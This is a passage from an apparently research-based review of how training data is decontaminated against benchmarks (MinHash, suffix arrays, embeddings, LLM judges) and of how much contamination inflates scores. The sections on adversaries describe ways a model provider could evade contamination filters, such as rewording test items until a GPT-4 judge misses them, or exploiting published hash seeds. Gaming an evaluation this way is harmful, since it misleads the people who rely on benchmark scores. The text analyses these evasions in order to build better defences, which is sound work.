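In 1995 Broder worked at the laboratories that built AltaVista, an early web search engine. Broder (2000) recalls in *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* that a colleague complained that half of the first page of results was often many variants of the same document. The variants differed in things like formatting, small corrections, logos and the webmaster's signature. Broder and three colleagues applied the method to 30 million web pages, with a threshold of 0.5, and found 3.6 million clusters of similar pages. Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997) also proposed using it for other tasks, such as finding pages that had moved and identifying copyright violations.

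For a search engine, 0.1 is the right similarity score for a long page that quotes a short question, because most of the page is new and hiding it as a duplicate would deprive the user of that text. In decontamination, the rest of the page is irrelevant, because a model can learn the question whatever else is on the page. The developer needs to detect the passage containing the question, and a score that accurately measures the similarity of whole documents can miss it.

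MinHash works better on a test set when its items are documents of the same kind as the training data. Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training data for 4.6 percent of the validation documents in C4, a large web corpus, and for 14.35 percent of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The duplicates were often the same article on several news sites, or machine-generated pages that differed only in names and dates. A benchmark of short questions has few matches of this kind.

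### Measured performance on altered text

Silcock and colleagues tested MinHash on articles that American newspapers had reprinted from news agencies between 1920 and 1977. Editors had shortened many of them, and OCR had introduced errors. Annotators went through every front-page article from 973 newspapers on a few randomly chosen days and grouped those that came from the same original. With five-word shingles, the average Jaccard similarity between two reprints was 0.23, far below the thresholds in use today. Nineteen percent of the pairs shared no 10-gram.

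The researchers scored each method by how well its groups matched the annotators', on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. MinHash scored 73.7, with settings tuned on a separate day's articles. Computing the overlaps exactly, instead of estimating them by hashing, raised the score only to 75.0. A neural network they trained for the task scored 91.5. Hashing error therefore explains very little of MinHash's shortfall, most of which came from measuring similarity by shared shingles.

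They also searched RealNews for copies of benchmark texts. For ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension benchmark drawn from news, the neural network found duplicates of 519 of the 7,132 texts, and about 3 percent of a hand-checked sample were false matches. MinHash, with 10-grams and a threshold of 0.8, found duplicates of two. The comparison does not show how much of this gap comes from rewording and how much from differences in length, because the network reads at most the first 512 tokens of a text and so ignores much of what a long article adds, whereas MinHash counts all of it.

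In *RETSim*, Zhang, Vallis and colleagues (2023) altered Wikipedia texts in 41 languages by randomly inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping up to a quarter of the words and characters, and up to a quarter of the sentences and paragraphs. They then measured how often each method ranked the original of an altered text first. MinHash did so 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 97.7 percent for RETSim, the small neural network they had built. MinHash did worst on typing errors, which change every shingle that includes the misspelled word. It scored only 17 percent in Chinese and 22 percent in Japanese, probably because the shingles were runs of words and these languages do not put spaces between words.

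These figures understate what a well-configured filter could do. Zhang and colleagues used ten hashes, so the estimated similarity could take only 11 values, and many candidates must have tied. The task was also to rank the original first, which is harder than noticing that two texts are similar. They used 256 hashes on another dataset, made up of titles and abstracts of scholarly articles, and MinHash was 91.8 percent accurate, about one percentage point below RETSim. Those texts are roughly equal in length, and the near-duplicates are mostly revisions of the same article, which is close to the task Broder designed MinHash for.

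The same paper has results for spam emails, some of which the senders had padded with random words, but those results are for SimHash, a different fingerprinting method. MinHash did far worse on real semantic duplicates of benchmark problems than in any of these experiments. Spiesberger and colleagues found that it removed less than 0.1 percent of the duplicates, even when combined with a 13-gram containment check.

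### An adversary who knows the hash functions

The proof that minimums match with probability s assumes that nobody chose the documents with the hash functions in mind. A developer who publishes a pipeline with its random seeds, so that others can reproduce the results, also reveals the hash functions. Someone could then, in principle, search for a text that is similar to a test item but has a different signature.

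Theorists have studied related attacks. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (2024) considers an index of bit strings, where distance is the number of positions at which two strings differ. An attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers can construct a string that is close to a stored one but that the index fails to match to it. The attack fails in some settings, such as when the index uses a very large number of hash functions. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) examines sketches, including MinHash sketches, that estimate how many distinct elements a set has. It shows that an attacker can find a set for which the estimate is badly wrong. For the standard estimators, the attack uses a number of queries proportional to the size of the sketch. *One Attack to Rule Them All* (2024) extends this kind of attack to broader classes of sketches.

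None of these results is about estimating Jaccard similarity, so they show only that guarantees of this type can fail when inputs depend on the hash functions. Padding and rewording are a more basic problem for decontamination because they lower the true similarity, so even an accurate estimate will be low. Keeping the hash functions secret protects against the attacks in these papers, but not against padding or rewording.

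### Matching passages instead of documents

Containment solves the padding problem, and Broder's 1997 paper includes a way to estimate it. The program keeps every shingle whose hash is divisible by some number, rather than a fixed number of minimums. If that number is 5, it keeps a random fifth of the document's shingles, so the fingerprint grows with the document. Limiting the fingerprint's size makes padding effective again, and Broder warns that estimates for very short texts in much longer ones are "rather error prone". If the program keeps about 100 of a book's 50,000 shingles, or one in 500, it has a 90 percent chance of keeping none of the question's 50.

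A developer who wants to decontaminate data can usually skip the MinHash estimate, because benchmarks are small enough for a program to count exact matches directly, as the containment rules in the previous section do. MinHash was designed to reduce the computation needed to compare a huge collection with itself. Containment also tolerates more rewording, though a thorough paraphrase still evades detection. Two isolated changes to the 54-word question leave a containment of 0.8, compared with a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, because containment's denominator doesn't include the new shingles.

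Another option is to cut documents into smaller pieces, which must be close to the length of the question, and compare each piece with the test items. Suppose a 54-word window slides along the page. A window that starts d words too early or too late shares 50 − d shingles with the question out of 50 + d in total, so the similarity stays above 0.8 only if d is at most 5. Windows must therefore start at least every 11 words, which means about 42 signatures for a 504-word page instead of one. Even then, a single changed word is enough to push a badly aligned window below 0.8, and questions of other lengths need windows of other lengths.

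Zhang and colleagues used RETSim, a neural network, to compare text in chunks of 512 characters. In the English part of a Wikipedia dataset, it found a matching chunk elsewhere in the training data for 12.77 percent of documents. RETSim found duplicates for 3.17 percent when it compared whole documents, and MinHash found them for 0.47 percent. RETSim took 46 times as long as MinHash on an ordinary processor, but only 1.5 times as long on a high-end graphics card. Long documents also produce more chunks to store and search.

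Lee and colleagues used a third technique, the suffix array, to find exact repeated passages of any length. The program joins all the documents into one long string and sorts every position in it by the text that starts there. In "banana", for example, the endings "ana" and "anana" are next to each other in the sorted list, showing that "ana" occurs twice. One pass through the list finds every repeated passage, however much other text surrounds it. They deleted passages of 50 or more tokens that occurred more than once, but if a passage was in both the training and the test data, they kept the test copy.

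For C4, which is 350 gigabytes, building the suffix array took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and the array took up 1.5 terabytes. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* describes this as negligible compared with the resources needed to train a model. The 50-token minimum for a match is a more serious limitation. The paper reports no false matches among the 25-token passages inspected, and it doubles that length to be safe. In a dataset of single sentences from news commentary, 90 percent of the documents were shorter than 50 tokens, so the method could not have matched them even if they were identical. Many test questions are also that short. A question of 50 to 99 tokens goes undetected if one token in the middle is changed, because at most 49 matching tokens remain on either side.

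## Embedding search and language-model judges

The filters in the last two sections compare wording, so a thorough paraphrase or a translation gets past them. Embedding search compares meaning. It uses a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The question about Janet's ducks and its paraphrase share no run of more than four words, but their embeddings should be close.

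Different problems on the same topic also have similar embeddings. Some developers therefore add a second step, in which they ask a language model, called an LLM judge, whether two similar texts are the same problem.

### How the search works

The developer first splits the training data into chunks, because an embedding model accepts only a limited amount of text and a single vector for a whole book would reveal little about any one page. Spiesberger and colleagues kept chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. The model then computes a vector for every chunk and every test item, and the filter compares them by cosine similarity:

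cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Identical texts score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

The filter can then remove every chunk whose similarity to some test item reaches a threshold, or list the k chunks most similar to each test item for closer inspection. With M chunks and N test items there are M × N similarities to compute, but each is only a short sum. Running the neural network M + N times takes most of the computation. A developer can reuse the vectors for the training data when a new benchmark comes out.

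### Why no single threshold works

Roy Dipta and colleagues removed training claims whose similarity to a test claim was 0.90 or more. *Physics-R1* (2026), which describes a collection of physics olympiad problems, uses a threshold of 0.85. Yang and colleagues used 0.5 for MMLU. These thresholds are not comparable, because each embedding model has its own scale. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that random pairs of comments have an average similarity of 0.111 under mpnet, 0.520 under BGE and 0.924 under DeBERTa. A threshold of 0.9 would be very strict with mpnet, but with DeBERTa it would flag the typical unrelated pair.

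The choice of threshold also depends on the filter's purpose. Roy Dipta and colleagues wanted variety in their training data, so they used a threshold of 0.70 to remove repeats within it. They therefore removed a training claim with a similarity of 0.8 to another training claim, but kept one with the same similarity to a test claim.

Even with one model and one purpose, the right threshold depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities among questions within each of several MMLU subjects and found very different distributions. A threshold of 0.8 may work for abstract algebra but misses reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flags many unrelated algebra questions. Shared vocabulary is a likely cause. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) explains that cybersecurity texts resemble one another by default, so the model's developers raised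 their threshold to 0.8.

In Yang and colleagues' tests of their multilingual embedding model, a threshold of 0.5 was too low for algebra and much too high for US history. They used the same question pairs as for the 10-gram filter, 100 matched and 100 random for each subject. Judging by its F1 scores on exact copies, the model flagged 13 of the 100 random pairs in algebra, two in US history and none in sociology. Its F1 score on reworded US history questions implies that it caught only about six of the 100.

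Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the share of true duplicates changes with similarity. For each test item, they sampled 100 chunks from the most similar 0.1 percent of the training data and had a language model label the pairs. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1 percent of pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and above 0.8 it was 60 to 85 percent. If a filter removed everything above 0.8, 15 to 40 of every hundred chunks it removed would be harmless, and it would miss every duplicate that scored lower. Since very few chunks score above 0.8, the duplicates it missed could easily outnumber those it removed.

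Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, checked similarity thresholds against human judgment. Xin compared sixteen public datasets of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning with six benchmarks, including GSM8K. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs without seeing the similarity scores. Xin decided in advance to accept a threshold only if at least 90 percent of the pairs it flagged were contamination, counting uncertain cases as errors. None of the five thresholds, from 0.80 to 0.98, met this target. In a separate sample of 80 training problems, the 0.80 threshold would have removed 59, but the reviewers judged 52 of those to be different problems from the test items they resembled.

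The rules that Xin tested also removed anything that word matching flagged, which made the high embedding thresholds look worse than they were. The published figures allow the effects of word matching and embeddings to be separated. At a threshold of 0.98, all the false alarms came from word matching. At 0.95, about a third of the pairs that only the embeddings flagged were contamination in the data used to choose a threshold, compared with about 97 percent in the data that Xin held back for testing. Both estimates come from small samples, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a threshold tuned on one dataset may not work on another.

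At a threshold of 0.80, only 5 to 16 percent of the pairs that Xin's rule flagged were contamination, whereas most of Spiesberger and colleagues' pairs above 0.8 were duplicates. The two studies used different embedding models, different kinds of problems, and different definitions of a duplicate (see the end of this section).

### Paraphrases, translations and code

Yang and colleagues tested two embedding models on the MMLU pairs. Multi-QA is a small model for matching questions with answers, and the other model is multilingual. They also tested their own method, the LLM decontaminator, which uses GPT-4 as a judge. For HumanEval, they made 200 pairs in the same way, with the solutions rewritten in Python or translated into C or JavaScript, and raised Multi-QA's threshold to 0.6. The table gives F1 scores. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the 10-gram filter scored 0 in every row.

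| Altered items | Multi-QA | Multilingual | LLM decontaminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, reworded in English | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Sociology, reworded in English | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
| US history, reworded in English | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| Algebra, in Chinese | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, in Chinese | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history, in Chinese | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
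| HumanEval, rewritten in Python | 0.938 | Not tested | 0.995 |
| HumanEval, in C | 0.774 | Not tested | 0.974 |
| HumanEval, in JavaScript | 0.788 | Not tested | 0.980 |

Embeddings detect English paraphrases much better than word matching does. For translations, detection depends almost entirely on the embedding model. Multi-QA caught about one in 100 of the sociology questions translated into Chinese, while the multilingual model caught them all. But the multilingual model failed on English paraphrases of US history questions, even though it caught Chinese translations of questions from the same subject. This failure, which the paper does not explain, is a reason not to assume that a multilingual model is always the safer choice.

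Translating code into another programming language lowers the scores less than translating text into Chinese, at least for Multi-QA. Yang and colleagues also tried embeddings from CodeLlama, a language model for code, with a threshold of 0.9. These scored 0.903 on rewritten Python, but 0.438 on C and 0.503 on JavaScript, no better than guessing. Surprisingly, the model trained on code did worse, which may be partly due to the choice of threshold.

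Newer models do find such pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues used llama-embed-nemotron-8B, which matched an MBPP task about the volume of a sphere to a function in C, and a task about sorting a dictionary to Python code with a comment in Chinese. These examples show that the search can find matches across languages, but not how often it misses them. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried UniXcoder, an older embedding model for code, with a threshold of 0.8, it flagged only 0.2 percent of the MBPP duplicates they had found.

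Translated test items are worth looking for because training on them can raise scores in the original language. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* by training models on translated test sets, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that Arabic translations had the same effect on the English MMLU scores of four models. But *Physics-R1* lists translation among the changes that its checks could plausibly miss. Developers who translate data themselves can avoid the problem by filtering the originals first, as Idahl and colleagues did, but that does not help with translations already on the web.

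The scores in the table are also higher than a filter would achieve on real data, because half the pairs in the test were matches. Multi-QA flagged two of the 100 random algebra pairs, which barely affects its F1 score. But at that rate, Multi-QA would wrongly flag 20,000 of a million unrelated algebra questions for each test question.

### Chunk length and surrounding text

Padding lowers Jaccard similarity by a predictable amount. Its effect on an embedding is harder to calculate, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Many embedding models compute one vector per token and average them. Suppose that a test question makes up a share p of a chunk, and that the question and the rest of the chunk, taken separately, would have vectors of equal length at right angles. The similarity between the chunk and the question is then

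cos = p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

The similarity is 0.71 if the question fills half the chunk, and 0.12 if a 504-word page quotes a 54-word question. Real similarities will usually be higher, because the vectors of unrelated texts are rarely at right angles. Averaging the vectors of a chunk's parts is a reasonable approximation, but it isn't exact, because the network also lets each token's context affect its vector. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, found that a weighted sum of the vectors for a document's sentences accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in the document's vector.

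Their main experiment inserted meaningless placeholder text into essays, reviews, Reddit posts and scientific papers, and compared each document's embedding before and after. When the filler came at the end and made up a fifth of the text, the similarity was 0.963 for one group of models and 0.968 for another, close to the 0.97 that the formula predicts. The same amount of filler at the beginning lowered the similarity to 0.885 and 0.819. A third group, which encodes word order differently, barely changed in either case. Most of these models therefore give extra weight to the beginning of a text, which on a web page is often a menu or a greeting rather than the question.

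The experiment covers only mild padding. The longest insertion was as long as the original document, but a page that quotes a test question can be ten or more times as long as the question.

Text length may itself affect similarity scores. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* reports that when the same 20,000 comments were cut to lengths between 10 and 150 words, a measure of their similarity to one another under BGE rose from 0.452 at the shortest length to 0.612 at the longest. A threshold that works for short chunks may therefore give more false alarms on long ones. By contrast, *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no single component of the embedding that was correlated with length strongly enough to matter in 4,410 examples. But weak correlations in hundreds of components could still add up, and the paper studied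 paraphrases of the same paragraph, not unrelated texts.

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that averaging and changes of topic cause most of the problems attributed to text length. The researchers tested this by lengthening texts by repeating each sentence, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random ones. If they are right, a long discussion of Janet's ducks would hide the question less than a page about several subjects would.

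None of these studies tested padding directly by putting benchmark questions into longer pages and counting how many an embedding search missed. *OpenThoughts* (2025), on training data for reasoning models, comes closest. It deliberately contaminated a dataset, partly by placing test questions in a longer context, and its filter missed only 12 of 3,092 contaminated items. But the filter compared characters and n-grams, not embeddings, and the paper's example of a longer context is a short request for help with the problem.

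A developer can reduce dilution by using short, overlapping chunks and taking the highest similarity among them, though this requires computing and storing many more vectors. Zhang and colleagues found four times as many near-duplicates by comparing chunks as by comparing whole documents, which suggests that chunking is worthwhile. Length limits can also cause a search to miss a question. Spiesberger and colleagues' minimum of 50 tokens excludes short questions that stand alone, and the embedding model in Xin's pipeline reads only the first 256 tokens of each text, which is enough for most mathematics problems but not for most web pages.

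### Adding a judge

For each test item, Yang and colleagues' LLM decontaminator first retrieves the k training texts with the highest cosine similarity. It then prompts GPT-4 to judge whether each retrieved text and the test item are the same problem. Because retrieval ranks texts instead of applying a threshold, it works the same whether unrelated texts in a subject typically score 0.2 or 0.6. GPT-4 judges k pairs per test item, regardless of the size of the training data.

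The judge's advantage in the table above is that it never fails badly. Its lowest score is 0.940, whereas each embedding model scored close to 0 on at least one kind of alteration. On English paraphrases, which are easy cases, the judge did slightly worse than Multi-QA in algebra and sociology.

Xin's results show the benefit on more realistic data. One of the rules removed exact matches and sent most of the uncertain pairs to a judge. On the held-out data, 98.1 percent of the pairs it flagged were contaminated, and it flagged 98.2 percent of the contaminated pairs. None of the five embedding thresholds reached 90 percent on both measures. The rule with the judge removed 1,314 of the 1.67 million training problems, while the 0.80 threshold removed 16,067.

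It did less well on the other part of the data, where reviewers could not decide about some of the pairs it flagged. If all the undecided pairs were errors, 81 percent of its flags were correct, which is below Xin's target.

### Retrieval limits the judge

The judge can identify only the duplicates that the search retrieves. If the search retrieves 80 percent of all duplicates and the judge identifies 95 percent of those, the pipeline finds 76 percent, and a better judge could raise that to at most 80 percent.

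Yang and colleagues gave the judge ready-made pairs, so their F1 scores do not reflect this limit. The judge scored 0.950 on Chinese sociology questions, but a pipeline that used Multi-QA for retrieval would probably never send it most of those questions. Xin's 98.2 percent has the same limitation, as the paper acknowledges, because it is a share of the contaminated pairs that the pipeline had already retrieved. The search retrieved only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 or enough shared wording, so the figure excludes duplicates with neither.

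Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for 28.4 percent of Codeforces problems when they checked only the most similar training text, and for 75.9 percent when they checked the 100 most similar texts in each of five training datasets. They expect that a deeper search would find duplicates for more problems. For about 90 percent of MBPP problems, the most similar text was already a duplicate.

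In at least two of their searches, Yang and colleagues set k to 1, so the pipeline could find at most one duplicate of each test item. One duplicate is often enough to show that an item is contaminated, but removing it does not remove the contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that a typical MBPP problem has between tens and a hundred duplicates in the data they searched, so removing one would make little difference to what a model learns.

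### Heavier rewording

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the LLM decontaminator against a provider that wants to evade it. It detected more than 97 percent of the test items after ordinary rewording. They then had GPT-4 change the items much further to make them unrecognisable. The detection rate fell to 50.2 percent for TruthfulQA, 28.9 percent for ARC-Challenge, 21.4 percent for GSM8K and 11.9 percent for MMLU. Another round of rewriting lowered the rate for TruthfulQA to 25 percent.

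These rates are still far above those of the 8-gram filter, which caught less than 1 percent. But they show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary paraphrases is a poor guide to how well it detects those of an adversary who has access to a similar judge. Such an adversary can also discard whatever the judge detects, as Dekoninck and colleagues did before training on the rest.

Some of the items the judge missed may no longer have been duplicates. The judge should pass a rewrite that changes the meaning of the question, and nobody checked by hand how many of the missed items had changed in this way. Training on the missed items still raised scores, though by less than training on more lightly reworded items, so at least some of them kept content that helps on the benchmark. The judge was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably detect more, but the rewriter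 could use a current model too.

### The judge's errors and the cost

Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against their own labels for 190 pairs. It recognised at least 96 percent of the pairs they had labelled exact or equivalent. It did worse when the training problem was more general than the test item, missing 30.4 percent of such pairs for Codeforces and 16.5 percent for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates.

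The effect of that last figure depends on what share of the retrieved pairs are duplicates. Suppose the judge recognises 96 percent of duplicates and wrongly accepts 5 percent of other pairs. If it sees 10,000 pairs of which 70 percent are duplicates, it will flag 6,720 correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 1 percent are duplicates, as happens at low similarity scores, it will flag 96 correctly and 495 wrongly. Searching deeper therefore finds more duplicates but also many more false matches. To address this, Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check every pair that the first judge flagged.

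Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. Xin's two reviewers gave the same label to 89.4 percent of the 594 pairs, and a third review settled the rest. If one reviewer's labels were treated as correct, an automatic judge that matched them as often as the other reviewer did would appear to be wrong on about one pair in ten.

Embedding takes much more computation than word matching. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 graphics processors, or roughly 380 processor-hours. That covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1 percent of its pretraining data. Nearly all of the 260 gigabytes was pretraining text, so embedding the whole pretraining corpus would take about a hundred times as long, or more than six months on the same machine. A company that trains large models has enough processors to do this in days, but most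 outside auditors do not. Smaller embedding models need less computation. Xin's has 0.6 billion parameters, while Spiesberger and colleagues used one with 8 billion.

The judge adds computation that grows with the number of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues gave the judge up to 500 candidates per item, 100 from each of five datasets. At 500 candidates per question, the 14,042 questions in MMLU would require about seven million judgments. Developers also often filter against many benchmarks at once. The *K2-Horizon* team, for example, removed matches with all 18 benchmarks on which it reported results.

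A smaller model can do some of this work. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models to imitate their judge. On unseen pairs, the models found 89 percent of the duplicates the judge had identified for MBPP and 84 percent for Codeforces, and about 97 percent of the pairs they flagged were correct by the judge's standard. The models will also have learned the judge's mistakes. The team suggests releasing a small model like these to filter training data in place of similarity thresholds.

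### The dispute over what counts as a duplicate

A judge needs a definition of "the same problem", and researchers do not agree on one. The hardest case is a problem in which only the names and numbers change. Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. In the test question, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training question, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages. The answers are 50 and 47, so a model could get the test question right by memorising the steps of the training solution, but not by memorising its answer.

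*Physics-R1* counts such pairs as duplicates. Its judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether two problems were close duplicates, including numerical variations, or merely on the same topic. Xin's reviewers labeled problems with changed numbers separately, and Xin treated them as legitimate training data. This affects Xin's main result, because some of the 52 problems that Xin counts as wrongly removed at the 0.80 threshold may have been numerical variations, which *Physics-R1* would count as correct removals. Xin's tables do not separate these from problems that were merely related to the test item or unrelated to it.

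Xin's main reason for keeping such problems is that mathematics datasets contain many problems built from the same few templates, and removing every variation would deprive developers of a lot of useful practice material. GSM8K also released the question about Diane for training. The argument for removing them is that developers present benchmark scores as evidence of reasoning, and a model that has learned one template can answer the question with little reasoning. Yang and colleagues worry that models trained on such variations will do poorly on anything that does not fit the pattern.

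A training problem that is more general than the test item raises a similar difficulty. One MBPP task asks for a function that reports whether two lists share an element. Spiesberger and colleagues matched it to a training exercise that asks for a list of all the shared elements. Anyone who can do the exercise can do the test task by checking whether that list is empty, so the exercise is a duplicate under their definition. A training problem that solves only part of the test item does not count. Their judge was also least reliable on pairs like the MBPP one, so the disagreement over definitions and the measurement errors affect the same cases.

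The wording of the judge's instructions can unintentionally change what counts as a duplicate. For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues asked the judge whether two tasks were the same. For Codeforces, they asked whether seeing the training problem could help with the test problem, and a shared key insight was enough to make two problems related. This looser standard may partly explain why different problems with the same algorithm make up a larger share of the Codeforces pairs than of the MBPP pairs.

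Developers can report their results clearly without settling the dispute. They can have the judge sort matches into categories, as both Xin and Spiesberger et al. did, and publish the number in each along with the categories they removed. Readers can then decide for themselves whether to count questions like Diane's as contamination.

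## How much rewritten test questions raise scores

To measure how much the test questions that decontamination misses raise scores, researchers deliberately add duplicates of test questions to the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without them. The most informative experiments duplicate only some of a benchmark's questions. The score gain on those questions includes the effects of both memorisation and practice with that type of question, and the gain on the other questions shows how much came from practice. For example, a model that memorises the answer to one GSM8K question gets one more question right, whereas a model that learns how GSM8K questions work improves on both groups.

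### Training on an entire rewritten test

Yang and colleagues report the largest gains. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (2023) on rephrased test questions from MMLU and GSM8K, and CodeLlama on rewritten HumanEval solutions. The table gives percentage scores for the versions with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Training text | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 28.7 | 36.0 |
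| Reworded in English or Python | 85.9 | 95.3 | 81.1 |
| Translated into Chinese or C | 80.9 | Not tested | 48.2 |
| Verbatim test set | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval. The 7-billion-parameter versions gained 37 points on MMLU, 72 on GSM8K and 35 on HumanEval from test questions reworded in the same language.

The MMLU scores in the table are for questions whose answer options were also reworded or translated. When the researchers changed only the questions, the larger model scored 89.9 after training on English rewordings and 93.7 after training on Chinese translations. The model had probably learned, in part, to recognise the text of the correct option, which is easier when that text has not changed.

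This is far more exposure than accidental contamination would cause. For MMLU, Yang and colleagues trained the model on the rephrased test 16 times, with no other text mixed in. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) calculate in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* that 10,000 benchmark questions, inserted once, would make up about 0.003 percent of the training data of a model with 774 million parameters. Yang and colleagues also trained on every test item, which left no unseen items for comparison. Some of the 67-point gain on GSM8K may come from general practice with word problems, which questions outside the test could also have provided.

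Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B for 36 passes on test sets translated into seven languages. They trained a separate model for each benchmark and language, and tested every model in English. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, every translation raised the score by at least 38 points. On MMLU, the gains ranged from 1 to 17 points. On ARC-Challenge, half of the 14 models scored lower than before, one of them by 15 points.

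Yao and colleagues suspect that the ARC-Challenge translations were poor, since they used Llama 3 8B to make them. MathQA's options are mostly numerals, which look the same in all these languages, so a model can learn the right option without connecting the languages. Training on French, Italian or Spanish translations generally raised English MMLU scores more than training on Japanese or Korean ones. But the largest gain on ARC-Challenge, 20 points, came from training Qwen, a Chinese company's model, on Chinese.

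### The cost of concealment

Dekoninck and colleagues used less benchmark data and held back half of each benchmark's items. They fine-tuned Phi-2 on general instructions mixed with the other half, and compared it with a Phi-2 trained on the instructions alone. The benchmark items appeared once or five times, making up 2 or 10 percent of the training data. The table shows the average gain in percentage points, calculated from the published scores on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

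| Benchmark text in training | Seen, one copy | Seen, five copies | Unseen, one copy | Unseen, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 22 | 43 | 8 | 11 |
| Reworded | 10 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Reworded until an LLM judge missed it | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The better a cheating provider hides copied test questions, the less it gains from them. Verbatim copies raise scores by 43 points, but any filter catches them. Ordinary rewording gets past most word matching and raises scores by 15 points. Rewording that also gets past a judge raises them by 8. Even a filter that providers can evade therefore limits the damage, because the rewording needed to evade it removes most of the gain.

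Comparing seen and unseen items helps explain the loss. With five copies, seen items gained 32 points more than unseen ones after verbatim training, 9 more after rewording, and only 2 more after heavy rewording. Heavy rewording removes nearly all the benefit of training on a particular item, but much less of the benefit of practice. A provider that disguises test questions this thoroughly therefore gets little more than practice, which it might have gotten from similar questions outside the benchmark.

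The gains on unseen items also vary by benchmark. Training on five verbatim copies raised scores on these items by 16 points on TruthfulQA and 15 on GSM8K, but by only 2 on MMLU. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that MMLU gained less because each question depends on specific knowledge, so learning one answer does not help with another.

A provider reports one score for the whole benchmark, which averages the two halves. Training on five copies of each item in one half raises that score by about 27 points for verbatim text, 11 for reworded text and 7 for heavily reworded text. The last figure is the least certain, because the researchers discarded the items that the judge recognised and had fewer left to train on. These figures are for Phi-2, an old and small model, but the paper reports similar results for GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B.

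A more recent model gained less from a few verbatim copies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six reasoning benchmarks. The resulting model averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, 10.8 points more than a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. The gain was 18 points on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and zero on the 2023 AMC. A third model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 percent, so in this case adding much more clean data raised scores more than adding the benchmark copies did.

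### From one wording to another

A reworded copy helps with a particular test item only if the model generalizes from the copy's wording to the original's. Several experiments test the opposite direction, by training on the original items and testing on reworded ones. After training on five verbatim copies, Phi-2 gained 33 points on rewordings it had never seen, compared with 43 on the originals. In *CleanScore* (2026), contamination raised one fine-tuned model's accuracy on ARC by at least 49 points, to 100 percent, and about half of the effect remained when the questions and options were completely reworded.

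*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. When the researchers tested the models on reworded problems, or on problems with the same wording but different numbers, scores fell to those of an uncontaminated model. This happened at every model size and every number of copies.

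The results may disagree because Phi-2 could already understand a paraphrase before it saw the test items, whereas the MATH models saw the copies while they were still learning the language. The type of answer is a less likely reason. On ARC a model picks an option, while on MATH it has to write out a solution, which it may be able to recite only when prompted with the exact wording. But GSM8K also requires a written solution, and Phi-2 kept most of its gain there when the wording changed.

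Rewording can also make a question harder or easier, which complicates all of these comparisons. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B the same 1,000 addition problems in seven wordings. Even before fine-tuning, the model did much better when asked to "find the sum" than when asked to "perform an addition operation on the numerical values". A lower score on a reworded test may therefore reflect a harder wording rather than the loss of a memorised answer.

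The same researchers tested whether training on varied wordings raises scores further. They trained one model on four wordings of each problem and another on a single wording repeated four times, then tested both on the three remaining wordings. The model trained on four wordings scored 61.4 percent, while the one trained on a single wording scored 71.0 percent. They suggest that when the wording stays fixed, training can focus on the arithmetic. Variety appeared to help in Yang and colleagues' HumanEval experiment, where the larger model scored 67.1 percent after training on translations of the test into five programming languages, compared with 48.2 percent after training on the C translation alone. But the five-language training set also contained more examples, which may account for the difference.

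### Gains on the rest of the benchmark

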